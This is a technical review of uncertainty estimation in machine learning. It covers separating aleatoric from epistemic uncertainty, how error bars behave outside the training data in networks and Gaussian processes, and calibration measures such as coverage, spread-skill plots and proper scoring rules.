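The true amounts of noise and ignorance are usually unknown, but a researcher can change one while holding the other roughly fixed. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments on classifiers. One shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which adds noise without changing the inputs, so only the aleatoric estimate should rise. The other cut the training set to as little as 1% of its size, which adds ignorance, so only the epistemic estimate should rise.

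It is not enough to check that each estimate follows its own kind of uncertainty, because an estimator that gave the total under both names would pass. De Jong and colleagues therefore also check that each estimate ignores the other kind. They combine the four results into the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error:

¼ ( |r(A, noise) − 1| + |r(E, data) − 1| + |r(A, data)| + |r(E, noise)| )

A and E are the average aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and r is their correlation with the loss of accuracy as the labels get noisier ("noise") or the training set gets smaller ("data"). A method that separates the two uncertainties perfectly scores 0, and one that reports the total uncertainty for both would score about 0.5.

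### Results from image classification

In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) found that the noise estimate changed with the method that supplied the epistemic part. They had expected it to stay the same, since noise is a property of the data. On photographs of faces showing eight emotions, Flipout gave zero epistemic uncertainty for all five images they examined, including some that it misclassified. They attribute this to Flipout's reduction of variance, but they had also disabled the prior, which normally keeps the weight distribution from shrinking towards a single point. De Jong and colleagues kept a prior, and Flipout had the best average score of any method, 0.36. Five images and some plots are enough to show that the split sometimes fails, but too little to estimate how often.

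Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran a much larger test on ImageNet photographs. They used twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions for each photograph, and split the uncertainty into two parts with the entropy formula. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller photographs, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. An alternative formula did no better at separating the two parts. Some correlation is legitimate because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, but the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

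They did find one pair of estimates with a correlation of only 0.15, one from an ordinary network's output and the other from the distance to the training images in feature space. The distance method had an advantage in the test on unfamiliar images because its developers' procedure tunes it on corrupted images, and the benchmark used corruptions of the same severity.

De Jong and colleagues object to using correlation as the measure. If the noisy inputs are also the ones with little data, two correct estimates must be correlated. Their own experiments, with ensembles and the entropy formula, gave a more mixed result. Lower is better in every row:

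| Source of error | ImageNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric part fails to follow label noise | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Epistemic part fails to follow data removal | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Aleatoric part responds to data removal | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Epistemic part responds to label noise | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
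| **Uncertainty Disentanglement Error** | **0.25** | **0.33** | **0.55** |

On ImageNet, the epistemic part passed and the aleatoric part failed. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained from scratch gave lower noise estimates as the training set shrank, although the images were no less ambiguous. The pretrained ensemble did slightly worse than using the total uncertainty for both parts. Its members all started from the same weights and hardly disagreed. Mucsányi and colleagues also used a pretrained network on ImageNet, which may explain some of the correlation they found there.

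The score has its own weaknesses. A correlation ignores the size of a change, so a tiny but steady drift in the wrong estimate counts as much as a large one. The score also averages over a whole dataset, whereas a scientist usually wants to know about one prediction.

### Results from regression

Part of the problem in classification comes from measuring uncertainty with entropy. Total entropy has a maximum for a fixed number of classes, so if the aleatoric part reaches it, the epistemic part must be zero. Variance has no maximum, so results from image classification may not apply to models that predict an energy, a heating rate or a temperature.

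A regression test needs data with known noise. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the usual datasets lack this. *Deeply Uncertain* (Caldeira and Nord, 2020) used a simulated pendulum instead. Its networks received the pendulum's length, mass, swing angle and ten noisy timings of its period, and predicted the acceleration due to gravity, *g* = 4π²*L*/*T*². Standard error propagation gives the correct uncertainty for each case. The table shows the correlation between this uncertainty and the networks' aleatoric estimate.

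| Noise in the training timings | Deep ensemble | Dropout with a learned rate | BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 1–10% | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| 1–20% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

When the range of noise was narrow, every method gave the same relative uncertainty for every pendulum. That value was about right on average, so a calibration plot could look excellent even though the estimates did not show which measurements were noisy. Caldeira and Nord recommend checking that the noise estimates vary from case to case and, if they don't, adding noisier examples to the training set.

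An estimate that rises with the noise can still be too high or too low. In *DeepUQ*, Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) added noise at three known levels to straight-line data and to simulated images of galaxies. The aleatoric estimate rose with the noise every time, but it agreed with the true value, within the scatter of the estimates, in only seven of twelve experiments with ensembles and two of twelve with evidential networks.

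The most thorough regression test so far also covers epistemic uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from known random functions with known noise. This let them compute the posterior under the correct prior and compare 17 methods with it on 312 tasks. The rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

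These results contradict the most pessimistic interpretation of the image benchmarks. Because of how the tasks were built, the true noise and the true posterior variance had a rank correlation of 0.42. The two estimated components had a correlation of 0.36 for a deep ensemble and 0.50 for dropout, so neither method was badly entangled by that standard, though one tree-based method reached 1.00. A correlation of zero would have been wrong on these tasks, although *HybridFlow* (2025) treats values nearer zero as better separation. Low entanglement also did not imply accuracy, since ranking the methods by entanglement gave a different order from ranking them by agreement with the truth.

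### How variance gets the wrong label

The noise output is a learned function of the inputs, so it can be wrong. In a second experiment, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori fitted networks to a curve whose noise grew steadily with *x*, using training data from 0 to 10. Beyond 10, the ensemble and Flipout gave a constant noise estimate, although the noise in the underlying formula keeps growing. A single network with the same two outputs gave an estimate that kept growing.

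Inside the training data, the noise estimate depends on how closely the predicted mean fits. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes how a large network that memorises noisy data comes to predict almost no noise. Once μ equals *y*, only the second term of the loss (*y* − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ² remains, and it falls without limit as σ² approaches zero. The paper proposes fitting the variance on held-out data that was not used to fit the mean.

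A mean that fits too loosely causes the opposite error, an overestimate of the noise. Over repeated measurements, the best σ² is on average the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the mean is off by 0.4, training pushes σ² towards 0.17, and 94% of that comes from error that a better fit would remove.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show this with an ensemble fitted to a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise. Regularization (penalties and other devices that keep a fit smooth) stopped the members from following the oscillations. The members all made similar errors, so the aleatoric estimate was too high and the epistemic estimate stayed low. A scientist relying on these labels would try to improve the measurements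 in that region, although they were already nearly free of noise.

The strength of the regularization therefore affects which label the variance gets. In *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025), Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues varied the penalties on the mean and on the noise separately. At one extreme, the network passed through every training point and estimated no noise. At the other, it predicted a constant and treated all the variation as noise. The change between these extremes was sharp, only a fairly narrow range of penalties gave sensible fits, and repeated runs differed substantially. The same pattern appeared in standard test data and in ClimSim, a large set of climate simulations. In *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023), a network with too weak a penalty on the noise raised its noise estimate over part of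 a sine curve instead of learning the curve. Penalising the noise more than the mean fixed this.

An ensemble can also underestimate epistemic uncertainty because its members differ only in their random starts. Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 independently drawn datasets, with ten random starts on each, and found a larger total spread than in a ten-member ensemble trained on one dataset.

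Even with perfect training, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would depend on the model. If an added input explains some of what looked like noise, that part of the uncertainty changes from aleatoric to epistemic, and it remains until the model has enough data to learn the input's effect.

The class of functions matters in the same way. Suppose the true relation is exactly *y* = *x*², with no noise, and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A quadratic model fits the data perfectly, so its estimated noise is zero. The best straight line is flat, at a height of 1/3, and the data scatter around it with a variance of 4/45, or about 0.09. In a Bayesian straight-line model with constant noise, this scatter counts as aleatoric uncertainty, although all of it comes from the choice of a line.

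### The error that neither part contains

With more data, the straight-line model's epistemic uncertainty understates its error even more. At *x* = 2, outside the data, the epistemic standard deviation is about 0.11 with 100 points and 0.011 with 10,000. The prediction is about 0.33, and the true value is 4. The estimated noise has a standard deviation of only 0.30, so it doesn't account for the error either.

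This happens because Bayes' rule only distributes probability among the candidate models. If none of them is right, the probability still concentrates on the best of them as data accumulate, so the posterior variance shrinks toward zero even though that model's error remains.

A large neural network can approximate a parabola easily, and Jiménez and colleagues accept that for flexible networks this kind of error shrinks towards nothing. They argue that regularization and limited data still bias the fit, as with the oscillating curve. Wizgall and colleagues write the expected squared error of a prediction as

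noise variance + posterior variance + (posterior mean − prediction)²

where the posterior is the correct one, which only a simulation can supply. The last term is the gap between the network's prediction and the best prediction that the data allow. The second and third terms together are the true epistemic uncertainty by their definition. For all 17 methods, the epistemic estimate followed the posterior variance more closely than it followed this sum, so it largely missed the third term. Some newer methods try to widen the error bar to allow for misspecification.

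Jiménez and colleagues advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately with held-out data. But the estimate is not always a lower bound, since dropout overestimated the epistemic uncertainty within the training data in Valdenegro-Toro and Mori's regression test.

### Where the ranking is enough

Many decisions don't require accurate values for the two kinds of uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues give the example of a camera system that cannot identify an object. If the object is unfamiliar, a person may recognise it, but if something is blocking the view, the system needs another picture. Similarly, a chemist choosing the next ten calculations only needs to know which arrangements of atoms have the most epistemic uncertainty. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), a reply to Jiménez and colleagues about classification, accepts that the spread of a well-calibrated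 model cannot include its bias, but argues that such a model can still be trusted locally.

The regression benchmark offers some support. The two best methods, both built on Gaussian processes, ranked inputs by epistemic uncertainty fairly well within the range of the data. Wizgall and colleagues then trained each method on white wines and used its epistemic estimate to pick out red ones. The score was the probability that a random red wine gets a higher estimate than a random white one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best two methods scored about 0.98, but so did a simple measure of distance from the training data. When the comparison included only red and white wines at equal distances, those two methods' scores fell to 0.53 and 0.55, and a deep ensemble did best with 0.67. A good ranking of familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect unfamiliar combinations of them.

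A more direct test would be to act on the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A researcher could add data where the epistemic estimate is highest, retrain the model, and check whether error falls more than when the same number of points is chosen at random, by total uncertainty, or by distance from the training data. To test the aleatoric estimate, the researcher could withhold a useful input, then restore it and check whether errors fall most where the estimate had been highest. If the separate estimates do no better than the total, the split adds nothing to the decision. Better results would justify using the split for that purpose but would not prove the estimates correct, since, as Wizgall and colleagues note, even exact epistemic uncertainty is not always the best guide to which data to collect next.

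## What happens to the error bar where there are no data?

Outside the training data, the spread between the predictions of plausible networks depends on how each network extrapolates. The activation functions, the prior and the approximation to the posterior determine this, so the error bar there reflects modelling choices more than evidence.

### How a network continues past its data

Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one. The output of a ReLU network with one input is therefore a series of straight segments joined at kinks. Training places the kinks where the data bend, and the output continues as a straight line past the last kink. Sigmoid and tanh are saturating activations, which level off for large positive and negative sums,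 so the output of a network built from them eventually goes flat.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks with 64 hidden units to *y* = *x*² between −3 and 3. All of them matched the curve almost exactly in that range. A ReLU network that continues past *x* = 3 with the curve's slope at that point follows the line 6*x* − 9, which gives 27 at *x* = 6 instead of the true 36. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

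They also tried GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in language models. The GELU network's prediction grew without limit on both sides. A single GELU unit goes flat on one side, but fitting a symmetric curve takes some units that flatten on the left and others that flatten on the right. At *x* = 200 the network predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

Linear extrapolation is accurate if the true function is linear outside the training data. For example, a ReLU network trained on the absolute value of *x*, over an interval that includes the corner at zero, extrapolates with almost no error. Other networks neither diverge nor continue the trend. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments in which the predictions of networks with many inputs moved towards a constant, close to the best single guess for the training data, as the inputs became less like that data. They therefore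 limit their claim about divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers.

### The error bar from a Bayesian last layer

The last-layer method is the easiest place to see how the error bar continues. Let φ(*x*) be the list of features that the fixed earlier layers compute, including a constant 1. The prediction is then a weighted sum, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁φ₁(*x*) + *w*₂φ₂(*x*) + …, and only the weights *w* are uncertain. The variance of a weighted sum adds up φᵢφⱼΣᵢⱼ over all pairs of features, where Σᵢⱼ is the posterior covariance of weights *i* and *j*. In matrix form,

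Var(*f*(*x*)) = φ(*x*)ᵀ Σ φ(*x*)

Σ doesn't change after training. The epistemic error bar can therefore grow outside the data only if the features do.

Suppose a model has a constant and one other feature, and the two weights are uncorrelated with a variance of 0.01 each. The variance of its prediction is then 0.01(1 + φ²), where φ is the value of that feature. With a linear feature, φ = *x*, the standard deviation at *x* = 10 is √1.01, or about 1.0. With φ = tanh(*x*), it is √0.02, or about 0.14, and stays at 0.14 for every larger *x*. The table compares these error bars with the errors when the truth is *x*². It assumes that the linear model continues along 6*x* − 9 and that the tanh model has levelled off at 20.

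| *x* | True value | Linear feature: standard deviation | Linear feature: error | tanh feature: standard deviation | tanh feature: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.0 | 49 | 0.14 | 80 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 | 289 | 0.14 | 380 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 9,409 | 0.14 | 9,980 |

The linear model's error bar widens, but the error, (*x* − 3)², grows much faster. At *x* = 10 the prediction is 49 standard deviations from the truth. The tanh model is off by about 570 standard deviations, and its error bar is essentially no wider at *x* = 100 than at *x* = 10. Correlated weights would change these numbers, but the error bar would still be bounded because the tanh feature is bounded.

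Ensembles can behave similarly. If every member saturates, their predictions level off at different constants and the spread stops growing. The spread can even fall, as it did for some interatomic potentials for carbon.

The same variance formula gives better news for classifiers. A two-class network computes a number *f* and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). In a ReLU network *f* continues as a straight line, so far from the data the network almost always assigns one class a probability close to 100%. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights prevents this. Averaging over the weights approximately replaces *f* with

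*f* / √(1 + π*v*/8), where *v* = φᵀΣφ

Far from the training data, *f* and √*v* both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio levels off and the confidence stays below a limit that is less than 100%. The proof assumes two classes, fixed ReLU features, Gaussian weights and this approximate formula. A second theorem covers a Gaussian distribution over the weights of all the layers.

The limit can be far from 50%. For one linear feature whose weight has mean 1 and variance 1, the ratio tends to 1.6 and the confidence to 83%. If the variance is 0.01, as in the regression example, the ratio tends to 16 and the confidence to 99.99999%.

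Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of their prior partly by requiring low confidence on random noise images. They then tested two-class networks on noise scaled up a hundredfold. Average confidence was about 99–100% for ordinary networks and 51–68% with the Bayesian last layer. The tuning makes this success less surprising, and it did not fully extend to networks with more classes. On MNIST's ten handwritten digits, confidence on very distant noise stayed at 99.9% with a Bayesian last layer but fell to 56% with one of their all-layer approximations. On three other image collections, the last-layer version gave lower confidence than the all-layer one.

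### Why a Gaussian process returns to its prior

In a Gaussian process with the standard kernel, exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²), the covariance between a new input and a training point falls to 0.0003 at a distance of four length scales. Far from all the training data, the variance therefore returns to its prior value and the prediction returns to the prior mean.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that this variance is a constant minus a sum of bumps centred on the training points. It resembles a constant minus an estimate of the data density, so it is good at detecting inputs far from the training data, but it contains no information about how the function behaves there. Suppose a Gaussian process is fitted to *x*² between −3 and 3, with a length scale of 1, a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of 5. At *x* = 10 it predicts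 0 ± 5, while the true value is 100. A prior standard deviation of 100 would have covered the error, but the modeller has to choose that number or estimate it from data between −3 and 3.

Changing the kernel changes the error bar, even when the data stay the same. In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) tested this on a particle physics problem with a known answer. They reconstructed the difference between the up-quark and down-quark content of a proton as a function of *x*, the fraction of the proton's momentum that a quark carries. Their 248 artificial measurements covered *x* from about 0.07 to 0.75.

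Theory suggests how this function behaves at the two ends, so Elmer and colleagues multiplied the Gaussian process by *x*^α(1 − *x*)^β. This improved the fit where there were data, but it also forced the error bar to zero at both ends, whatever the measurements. Between *x* = 0.001 and *x* = 0.0001, the prior standard deviation falls to a tenth of its value with α = 1 and to about a third with α = 0.5. At small *x* the narrow bands missed the true function, which they attribute to the assumed exponent. Neural networks fitted with α = 0.5 and α = 1 agreed in the data region but differed substantially below it, so the measurements could not be used to choose between the two extrapolations.

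### The prior over functions decides what counts as unfamiliar

D'Angelo and Henning argue that replacing approximate posteriors with exact Bayesian inference would not fix failures of this kind. They imagine a model with only two candidate functions, *g* and *h*, which differ at every input. Once a few precise measurements establish that *g* is correct, the epistemic uncertainty falls to zero everywhere, including far from the data.

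The argument assumes that one of the candidates is true. If so, zero uncertainty is correct, because *g* predicts correctly everywhere. But epistemic uncertainty cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because the model's assumptions can fully determine a prediction even far from the data.

A neural network has far more candidates than two, so D'Angelo and Henning also studied infinitely wide networks, whose posterior is exactly that of a Gaussian process. For ReLU networks, the prior variance grows with the square of the distance from the origin, regardless of where the data lie, and the covariance between two inputs doesn't depend only on the distance between them. On a two-dimensional problem with two clusters, the uncertainty followed the data much less closely than with the standard kernel. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed similar patterns. In an experiment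 that used pairs of handwritten digits for training, one image of clothing received a lower uncertainty than a test digit.

Other networks come closer to the standard kernel. One with cosine activations, for instance, gives almost the same pattern of uncertainty as the kernel on the two-cluster problem. The prior on the weights also matters. Under two different priors, the same network fitted a one-dimensional dataset well but gave very different error bars outside it. Methods that impose a chosen prior over functions do so only at inputs the user specifies in advance, and these are difficult to specify when the unfamiliar inputs are unknown.

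A model that predicts better can also be worse at detecting inputs outside its training data. On data from a periodic function, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the standard kernel. Its error bar stayed narrow far outside the data, because a periodic function repeats. This is an advantage if the true function is periodic, but a serious mistake otherwise. These demonstrations use small problems, and D'Angelo and Henning note that even the standard kernel's resemblance to a density estimate is likely to deteriorate badly as the number of input variables grows.

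### The gap between two clusters

An input can lie within the range of the training data and still be far from any training point. If an engineer runs a simulation only at low and high speeds, the middle speeds lie inside the convex hull of the training points, but a good error bar should still widen there.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that two common approximations often cannot widen it. Their proofs concern ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Suppose first that the hidden layer's incoming weights are fixed and the outgoing weights *w*ᵢ are independent. The variance of the output is then

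Var(*b*) + Σᵢ Var(*w*ᵢ) *h*ᵢ(*x*)²

where *b* is the constant term and *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of unit *i*. Each *h*ᵢ² is zero on one side of a kink and rises as a parabola on the other. A sum of such curves can't have a hump in the middle, so the variance in a gap never exceeds the larger of the variances at its two ends. This covers Monte Carlo dropout when dropout leaves the inputs alone.

A mean-field Gaussian also makes the incoming weights random, which weakens the bound. The variance in the gap is then at most the sum of the variances at the two ends. This holds on lines that pass through the origin, or that cross a coordinate plane at right angles, for points nearer to the origin or plane than both ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each end, it can't exceed 0.14 between them, however wide the gap. A better optimiser or prior can't remove this limit, because it comes from assuming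 that the weights are independent. In a true posterior the weights are correlated, so the uncertainty can rise between the ends. On a test with two clusters of data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the matching infinite-width Gaussian process both gave markedly higher uncertainty in the gap.

The theorems do not extend to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers both approximations can represent any continuous mean and variance. But training did not reach those solutions. The standard deviation in the gap was often about a tenth of that of the infinite-width Gaussian process, and adding depth did not fix this. Even when they started training from weights that gave a suitably wide error bar in the gap, maximising the evidence lower bound removed it.

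*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more favourable account of depth. It stresses the caveats of the one-layer theorem and shows that a three-layer mean-field network gave significant uncertainty in a gap where a one-layer network gave little. The three-layer network's uncertainty was still smaller than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's. The two sides disagree less than it first appears, since both find that deep mean-field networks can widen the error bar but widen it too little. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a different approximation, linearised Laplace, did far better than mean-field inference in gaps, but this method is harder to apply to large networks.

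A misleading error bar does practical harm when a researcher uses it to decide where to collect data. Foong and colleagues started with five random points from a ship-propulsion dataset with 14 inputs and added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the highest predicted variance. The table gives the root-mean-square error afterwards, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

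| Method | One hidden layer: chosen points | One hidden layer: random points | Four hidden layers: chosen points | Four hidden layers: random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by their uncertainty was far worse than choosing them at random for both approximations. The mean-field network never sampled the clusters nearest the centre of the data. With four layers, choosing by uncertainty made almost no difference, whereas it cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three.

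### When the exact posterior predicts worse

Sampling the posterior accurately removes the problem in gaps, but it can make a network less accurate than one trained in the usual way when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, studied this effect in networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, a Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network trained in the usual way. On heavily pixelated versions, it got 44% right and the single network 69%.

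They trace this to directions in which the training inputs never vary. In the MNIST digits, the corner pixels are always black, so their input value is always zero. The weights attached to those pixels have no effect on the fit, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise lights up a corner pixel at test time, the Bayesian network multiplies it by weights drawn at random from the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, so the single network it produces ignores the pixel.

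In a linear model, random weights that average to zero widen the error bar without changing the mean prediction, which is what a user would want. In a nonlinear network, they also shift the mean prediction. For example, if a ReLU unit receives 3*w*, where *w* is a standard Gaussian weight, its average output is about 1.2, although its output at the average weight is zero.

The general result applies to any linear relation that holds throughout the training inputs, provided the priors on the first layer are independent Gaussians of equal variance. The inputs satisfy such a relation if every training run used the same pressure, or if they include the fractions of a mixture, which always sum to one. The fractions will still sum to one when the surrogate is used, but the pressure relation will fail if someone changes the pressure.

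Deep ensembles avoid the loss of accuracy because each member is an ordinary trained network, but their error bars may not widen outside the training data. If weight decay has removed the response to an input that never varied in training, changing that input doesn't alter any member's prediction, so the spread between predictions stays the same. Without weight decay, the unused weights stay at their random starting values, so the predictions could still spread apart.

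Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many, but not all, of the shifted tests. By design, it also shrinks the random response that would widen the error bar in those directions. Their main comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the reported uncertainty would have warned a user about the pixelated photographs. The computation needed for sampling also limited the new experiments to small image networks.

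### Four methods on one curve

Haußmann and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, a mean-field BNN, a repulsive ensemble and a neural network with conformal prediction on a one-dimensional curve. The training data came from a limited range, with test points on both sides of it. Within that range, all four methods followed the curve about equally well and gave similar 95% intervals. Their coverage, the share of true values inside those intervals, was close to 95%.

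Outside the training data, the methods' predictions and interval widths visibly diverged. The Gaussian process's results depended on its kernel, and those of the three network-based methods depended on their architecture and training. Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage only for new cases from the same distribution as the held-out cases used to set its interval width, so its guarantee did not apply there.

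When Haußmann and colleagues added the outside points to the test, all four methods missed their stated coverage. They also divided each error by the stated standard deviation, which should give values centred on zero with a spread of one, and found broader, distorted distributions. Both checks pooled the inside and outside points, so the better results inside the interval made the failure outside it look smaller. A test on one toy curve isn't enough to rank the methods, and the researchers accept that a Gaussian process with a carefully chosen kernel may do better close to the data. But the four methods' agreement inside the interval didn't indicate how much they would differ outside it.

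## How can a prediction outside the training data be tested?

To test an extrapolation, a researcher needs some true values from outside the training data. The researcher can then check whether the predictions are accurate, whether the errors are about as large as the error bars imply, and whether the worst predictions have the widest error bars. A model can pass one of these checks and fail the others. For example, if every error bar is ten times too narrow, the widest ones may still mark the worst predictions. Error bars can also be the right size on average without helping to tell good predictions from bad ones.

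Suppose an engineer tests a surrogate on 100 cases. In 90 of them the input resembles the training data and the prediction is off by 1. In the other 10 the input is unlike the training data and the prediction is off by 5. Every prediction has a 90% interval of plus or minus 2. The interval contains the true value in all of the first 90 cases and none of the other 10, so its coverage is exactly 90%. Judged by that figure alone, the intervals look correct, but they don't warn the engineer about the larger errors outside the training data.

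### Are the error bars the right size?

Because coverage is an average over cases, correct coverage overall does not imply correct coverage at any particular input, as Haußmann and colleagues stress. They add that a misspecified model can also have correct coverage, so a coverage test doesn't show that the model is right.

Hinds, Koermer and Geyer (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained networks to estimate the composition of rocks from the light that a laser pulse produces, as an instrument on NASA's Curiosity rover does on Mars. On laboratory samples, the coverage of the 95% intervals from variational inference averaged 95% across nine oxides, but was only 80% for potassium oxide. Coverage of 100% for several other oxides raised the average.

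A model can also reach any coverage by making its intervals wide enough, so Hinds and colleagues also report an interval score, for which lower is better. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the true value lies outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end. On potassium oxide, the variational network scored 10.0 and a deep ensemble scored 2.8, although the ensemble's intervals were slightly wider.

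The miscalibration area extends the coverage test to every level at once. The researcher divides each error by its stated standard deviation. If the error bars are right and the errors are Gaussian, 4.5% of the results should exceed 2 in absolute value and 0.3% should exceed 3. The researcher then plots the observed share against the expected share at every threshold. The miscalibration area is the area between the resulting curve and the diagonal.

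An area of zero can result from opposite mistakes that cancel. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, simulated errors that were 25% too large for the narrow error bars and 20% too small for the wide ones. Each half had an area of 0.07, but together their area was close to zero. Seven of nine random forests that predicted how molecules divide between oil and water had an area of 0.01 or less, even though their narrow error bars were too narrow and their wide ones too wide.

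Weather forecasters often use a histogram for the same purpose. For each case, they record the probability the forecast gave to values below the one observed. These probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. As *SimCast-S2S* (2026) explains, a U-shaped histogram means that the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide. A flat histogram can hide mistakes that cancel out, so *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) requires a second check, the spread-skill plot.

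To make a spread-skill plot, the researcher sorts the cases by stated uncertainty, divides them into bins and plots the root-mean-square error in each bin against the typical stated uncertainty. If the uncertainties are well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Chemists call this error-based calibration, and Rasmussen and colleagues judge it better than the other measures they compared. The expected normalized calibration error condenses the plot into one number. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) defines it as the average gap between stated and observed variance, expressed as a fraction of the stated variance.

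Even this plot can miss the failure in the engineer's example. All 100 cases have the same error bar, so they fall into one bin. An interval of plus or minus 2 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.22, while the root-mean-square error is 1.84, so the plot would show that the error bars are too narrow on average. But if the engineer then widened them all to a standard deviation of 1.84, the point would lie exactly on the diagonal, and the new 90% interval of plus or minus 3 would still exclude the true value in every unfamiliar case. Sorting by stated uncertainty can't separate groups with the same stated uncertainty, so the engineer has to plot the unfamiliar cases separately.

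### Scores for the whole prediction

Some measures combine the accuracy of a prediction with the size of its error bar. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. The negative log-likelihood is a proper score, and it differs only by a constant from the loss used to train a two-output network. It includes half the square of the error, measured in standard deviations, so an error of 10 standard deviations adds 50 to the score for that case. A few overconfident predictions can therefore dominate the average. Rasmussen and colleagues point out that a more accurate model usually gets a lower (better) score even if its uncertainties are random. The score is therefore a fair test of uncertainties only between methods that make the same predictions, and a single value means little by itself.

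The continuous ranked probability score compares the cumulative forecast *F*(*x*), the stated probability that the outcome is at most *x*, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value *y*:

∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

For a forecast of a single value, this score equals the absolute error, so it has the same units as the data. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) notes that it penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. The penalty for overconfidence is much milder than under the negative log-likelihood, because it grows in proportion to the error rather than its square. A model can therefore have a good average score even if a few of its predictions are badly overconfident.

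### Does the uncertainty pick out the bad predictions?

The most common test of whether predictions with larger stated uncertainty tend to have larger errors is Spearman's rank correlation between stated uncertainty and absolute error. It measures only the order, so multiplying every error bar by ten leaves it unchanged. A correlation of 1 is the wrong target, because a prediction with a wide error bar can be close to the truth by luck. When Rasmussen and colleagues drew errors at random from the stated distributions, the correlation was about 0.55. It fell to 0.31 when the widest error bar was three times the narrowest, which they consider a realistic range for chemical data.

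Without a reference value, researchers interpret similar correlations between a model's error bars and its actual errors in opposite ways. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one group that took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence of a useful error estimate, and another that found 0.52 disappointing. They propose simulating errors from the model's own error bars about a thousand times and comparing the real correlation with the simulated ones. Their random forests had correlations of 0.10 to 0.14, compared with 0.18 to 0.21 in simulation. The forests fell short of the simulated values, but by much less than a comparison with a perfect correlation of 1 would suggest. For the best-trained forest, errors in the most uncertain bin were still nearly twice as large as those in the least uncertain one.

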